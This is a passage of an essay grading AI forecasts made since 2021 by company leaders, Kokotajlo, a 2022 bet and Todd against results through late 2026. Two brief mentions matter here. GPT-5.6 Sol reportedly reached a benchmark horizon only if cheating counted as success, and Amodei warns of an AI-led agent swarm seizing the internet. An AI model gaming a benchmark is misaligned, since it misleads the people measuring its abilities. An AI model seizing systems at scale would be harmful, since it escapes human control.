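The record is too thin to determine how large this correction should be. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined other forecasts of ten years or more and found few useful lessons, partly because so many were too vague to score. Simon's failures are a good reason to spread a forecast over more years and to ask for direct evidence about the hardest tasks, but they don't justify moving every date back by the 30 years he missed by.

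## Predictions by company leaders and forecasters since 2021

Since 2021, people who build or closely follow language models have made many predictions with deadlines only a year or two away, and enough of those deadlines have passed to check the results. These predictions are more useful for judging current forecasts than the failures of the 1960s, because many of the same people now give dates around 2030 for similar reasons. But company leaders often make predictions in interviews, where nobody asks what would prove them wrong.

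### Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

Most of the wording below comes from the blogger jessicata's yearly collection of AI predictions. The 2023 remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei appears in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | After an hour's talk, AI could seem "like a generally well educated human" in two or three years | 2026 | Plausibly met, but nobody defined a test |
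| Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed |
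| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, by "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can invent deep scientific conjectures, "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028–2030 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI may help "cure all disease" within a decade or so | About 2035 | Open |

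Each year, Musk has moved his predicted date for superhuman AI a year later, from 2025 to 2026 and then to the end of 2027. The last date, which he gave in August 2026, is for digital work only. His expected wait has shortened from just under two years in 2024 to a little over one. jessicata graded his first prediction "mostly false" rather than false, because AI was already ahead of people at some things and far behind at others.

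Amodei's prediction about code was wrong even at his own company. In May 2026, eight months after the first deadline, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Amodei never said whose code he meant or how to count it, and lines of code are easy to inflate because one short script can generate millions of them. The share is also a poor measure of productivity. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code in autumn 2025, but employees thought it made them only 20–40% faster.

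Sam Altman's prediction is harder to grade because he said "may" and because programmers already used coding agents widely in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss. OpenAI has also been too cautious. In 2025 it expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, but Todd says AI had solved hundreds of more important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

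None of the listed predictions by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come due. His test for AGI is unusually demanding because AI would have to come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous one about prime numbers, rather than prove one. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have now proved the Riemann hypothesis. That is a much greater achievement than most forecasters expected by 2026, but it doesn't meet Hassabis's test.

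### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

The date Anthropic gave in its boldest prediction is only months away. In a March 2025 blog post about its policy advice to the White House, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined them as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, such a system can also do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic's prediction is close to the 2030 half of the two-part claim, but its date is about three years earlier.

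Anthropic used weaker wording in the policy advice itself, writing only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay that the blog post cites for the forecast, Amodei allows that it could take much longer. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, Anthropic could therefore claim that it predicted only a possibility.

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to turn this into a prediction that could fail. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. In his interpretation, powerful AI must be able to do three things with almost no human help:

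- carry out AI research at least as fast as people would
- do the remote research work of almost any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction doesn't require that the AI be on sale or that there be enough chips to automate every company at once. Greenblatt would call it clearly false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. He considered AI research the easiest of the three to check, at least for people inside the companies.

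He also worked backwards to estimate what 2026 would look like if Anthropic were right. He compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length and filled in the steps.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Those that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
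| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's trend implied that at the end of 2026, AI would complete half of 16-hour benchmark tasks and 80% of three-hour ones, which is far from automating engineering. He expected real tasks inside companies to be harder than METR's. He also thought that skills that are rarely needed and hard to train could delay the full automation of engineering. After that, powerful AI might take another one to four years, because automated engineering might not quickly lead to automating all of AI research and then everything else.

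The evidence since then is mixed. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026, eight months earlier than the trend he used. AI has also helped people more than he expected. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic in October 2026, which by his conversion puts the company ahead of the September row. The conversion is rough, though, and AI may speed up progress in ways other than helping engineers.

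AI's ability to work alone has fallen far behind the same schedule. Greenblatt halves METR's horizons to convert them into tasks inside companies. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, from February 2026, becomes six hours, close to the one day in the March row. The June row requires a METR horizon of about 160 hours, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached only if cheating counted as success. In October, when the schedule has AI completing projects of many months, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. These are not the engineering tasks Greenblatt had in mind, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain it.

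Autonomy matters more for this prediction, since powerful AI has to do research without people. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that AI can't yet improve itself recursively. In his essay, Amodei also requires powerful AI to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Current AI meets the first requirement, but Zvi still finds it "remarkably bad" at writing.

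Anthropic's prediction has not failed yet, but it probably will. Greenblatt said in advance that he would raise his probability from 6% to 15% if AI progress matched the aggressive schedule in June 2026. Progress fell short of that schedule on autonomy, so about 10% seems reasonable. Even the AI Futures Project's November methods mostly put a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027 or later, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than such a researcher. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, Anthropic would have been wrong about the date but much closer than most of the experts surveyed.

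### Commercial motive and inside knowledge

Company leaders know things outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI have made AI companies enormously rich on a promise they have not kept. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at an expected value of more than $1 trillion. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Investors who thought superhuman AI was 30 years away would have little reason to fund this plan.

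If predictions were mainly advertising, however, the boldest ones should appear in documents written for investors, but Zvi finds that Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI in its filing and tries to sound like an ordinary company. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so a cautious filing doesn't prove that the bolder statements elsewhere are sincere. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that in six months to a year, a swarm of agents led by AI could be able to seize the whole internet. That warning might impress investors, but it also invites regulation. The word "could" makes it nearly impossible to grade, since he wouldn't be proved wrong if no swarm had seized the internet by September 2027.

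Inside knowledge is most useful for short-term forecasts. Company staff can try a model months before its release, and they know what is in training. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The prediction came true on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%. Outsiders could have made a similar forecast by extending METR's public trend, so his needed little inside knowledge.

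Inside knowledge doesn't lead everyone at a company to the same date either. In late 2025, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were the only people at Anthropic Greenblatt knew of who expected powerful AI so soon. A year later, 58% of the company's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027, according to Zvi's *AI #191*. Zvi thinks the figure should have been far higher. Many people with access to the models still doubted that Claude would make even one such discovery, which is a narrower achievement than matching Nobel winners across most fields.

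A company leader's statement about the next six months therefore deserves more weight than one about 2030. Leaders may have already seen the models due for release within six months, but they have no such evidence about 2030, and their commercial reasons for making predictions about it are just as strong.

### Kokotajlo's essay and the grading of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known record of any independent forecaster. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI development. In the story, companies train huge models on text and images, and in 2023 the public is wildly excited about chatbots while critics dispute whether the chatbots understand anything. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, close to outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in February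 2024.

Some of his details were wrong. He expected AI to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players online in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has happened far less than he described. He underestimated progress in mathematics, since his story for 2026 has useful AI assistants but no AI that proves famous conjectures. The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weaker evidence about forecasting in general. People remember it because it was right, and its successes largely follow from one correct idea, that larger language models would keep getting more useful.

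*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with others in April 2025, makes more specific predictions. Early in 2026 he and Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. It would arrive in March 2028 at a constant 65% of that pace, in October 2027 at 75%, and in May 2027 at 90%.

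A single percentage hides large differences between measures. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. But Naam finds that on OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. The average depends on how much weight the graders, who also wrote the scenario, gave to each measure.

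Grading forecasts by benchmark scores can also mislead. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog cites METR's finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this stricter standard cuts the implied time horizon from about 50 minutes to eight. If every model's time horizon shrank by the same proportion, progress would be just as fast, but AI would have started further from superhuman ability.

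### The 2022 bet

In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought talk of imminent AGI was overblown, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven listed events would happen before 2026. They offered different odds for a 2030 deadline. Unlike most predictions by company leaders, the bet had conditions set in advance and covered both digital and physical work.

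| Condition | Kind | Outcome by the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Digital | Met in 2024 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Digital | Met in substance in July 2025 |
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of exam questions | Digital | Unclear, because some of the official answers are wrong |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Digital | Unclear, because developers had largely stopped using the test |
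| A training run on $1 billion worth of hardware, or one of over 10^30 operations | Digital | Probably met, depending on how one prices the hardware |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away, without breakages, at nearly human speed | Robotic | Not met |
| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Robotic | Not shown |

The two mathematics conditions were enough to lose the bet. Both men had conceded by the end of 2023, before either condition came true, because language models were improving quickly. Losing the 2026 bet also meant losing the 2030 version, since anything that happens before 2026 also happens before 2030.

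One reader who worked with robots expected AI to miss both mathematics conditions even by 2030. He also expected it to miss the dishwashing condition, mainly because the robot had to work almost as fast as a person. He was proved wrong about mathematics within three years but may still be right about the robot. Gary Marcus has a similar record. He dismissed a forecast of great progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but his prediction that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product" fits the results so far.

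The bet has only two robotic conditions, and both require reliability as well as skill. The dishwashing robot, for example, must not break a plate, whereas the Olympiad condition requires five or six good proofs on one occasion. The stricter robotic conditions may therefore explain part of the difference between the digital and robotic outcomes. But surgeons and cooks also need to be reliable, so reliability is a fair requirement for the 2035 claim.

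### Todd's comparison of October 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

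| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
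| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Two mistakes by Todd explain some of the pattern. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb much faster than its early gains suggest. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

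The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. In 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians may need years to check the solution. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, AI has helped to solve one of the problems 14 years before 2040, even if the fluid-flow solution is wrong.

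Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose results differ from Todd's. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60%, against 72.6%). Only the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was far too low, by 20 percentage points. Two of the largest errors in Todd's table are in forecasts for 2026 or later, which left more time for progress to diverge from expectations.

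Collections of famous predictions suggest the opposite. Four of the five resolved predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger were wrong, and all four were too optimistic about AI. jessicata also finds that the predictions she graded for 2025 mostly overestimated progress. But both collections consist of striking public statements, which people who expect little to change in the next year rarely make, so they are better for judging the people who make headlines. Todd's evidence is better for judging typical forecasters because it comes mainly from people who answered a fixed set of questions, including those who expected little change.

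Grading a prediction as right or wrong also doesn't show how large the error was. In 2024 a forecaster posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked this prediction false, but it was probably about a year too early, while the AI researchers' median forecast was almost three decades too late.

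Todd's method has weaknesses too. He chose the questions and graded his own forecasts, though he published errors that make him look bad. Several of the questions measure nearly the same thing, since a better reasoning model raises mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. We therefore can't tell how well calibrated he is from the fact that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes another way to grade oneself. Its author had chosen five easier tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. If those estimates were good, AI should do about five of the ten tasks, which is easy to check. But the author delegated much of the scoring to AI models, which is a questionable way to test AI progress.

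Todd's rule for company leaders amounts to multiplying the time they say a development will take by between one and three. It is the least secure part of the comparison because leaders did not answer the same numerical questions as everyone else. The rule works fairly well for Amodei's prediction about code if only Anthropic's own code is counted. It fails for Musk's prediction that AI would surpass any single human at everything by the following year, because this had still not happened by December 2026, 33 months after he made it. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that powerful AI would arrive in about two years, which the rule would extend to between two and six years, or early 2027 to early 2031. That range is too wide to show whether the 2030 forecast will come true.

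### From scores in 2026 to every task in 2030 and 2035

People who expected fast progress have earned some credibility, but mostly on questions about test scores and revenue. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates predictions that AI would get much better very fast, which have come true, from predictions that it would transform the world, which so far have not. Todd correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A third kind of prediction, that AI will be superhuman at every non-robotic task, could come true without economic transformation but would require far more than high test scores.

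A hypothetical example shows how much the recent scores should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will surpass the best experts at every non-robotic task by 2030. If AI is going to do so, a rapid rise in scores by 2026 was very likely, say 90%. If it isn't, the rise was still fairly likely, say 60%, because AI might master tasks with checkable answers and then stall on the rest. After seeing the scores rise, she should raise her forecast from 30% to 39%.

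Results on real work separate the two possibilities better. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could by now complete most week-long research projects at AI companies if the 2030 forecast is correct, and a 10% chance if it is not. If AI could do this, her original 30% would rise to 68%. It can't yet, so her estimate falls to 19%. If she also counts the scores, as independent evidence, she ends up at 26%, slightly below where she started. Other numbers would give other results, but near-term success can't raise a long-range forecast by much if both believers and skeptics should have expected it.

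Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the mathematics Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. These forecasters may also have predicted dates that are too late for other digital tasks. Still, their error in mathematics is a poor estimate of their error in management or historical research, where no program can check the answers and far fewer forecasts have reached their target dates.

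The recent record offers even less support for the 2035 claim. None of the results in Todd's comparison involves a robot, and the robotic conditions in the 2022 bet were the ones that AI clearly had not met. The dishwashing condition remains a useful test. If no robot can put away the dishes quickly and safely by January 2030, robots will have at most six years left to surpass every cook, mechanic and surgeon.
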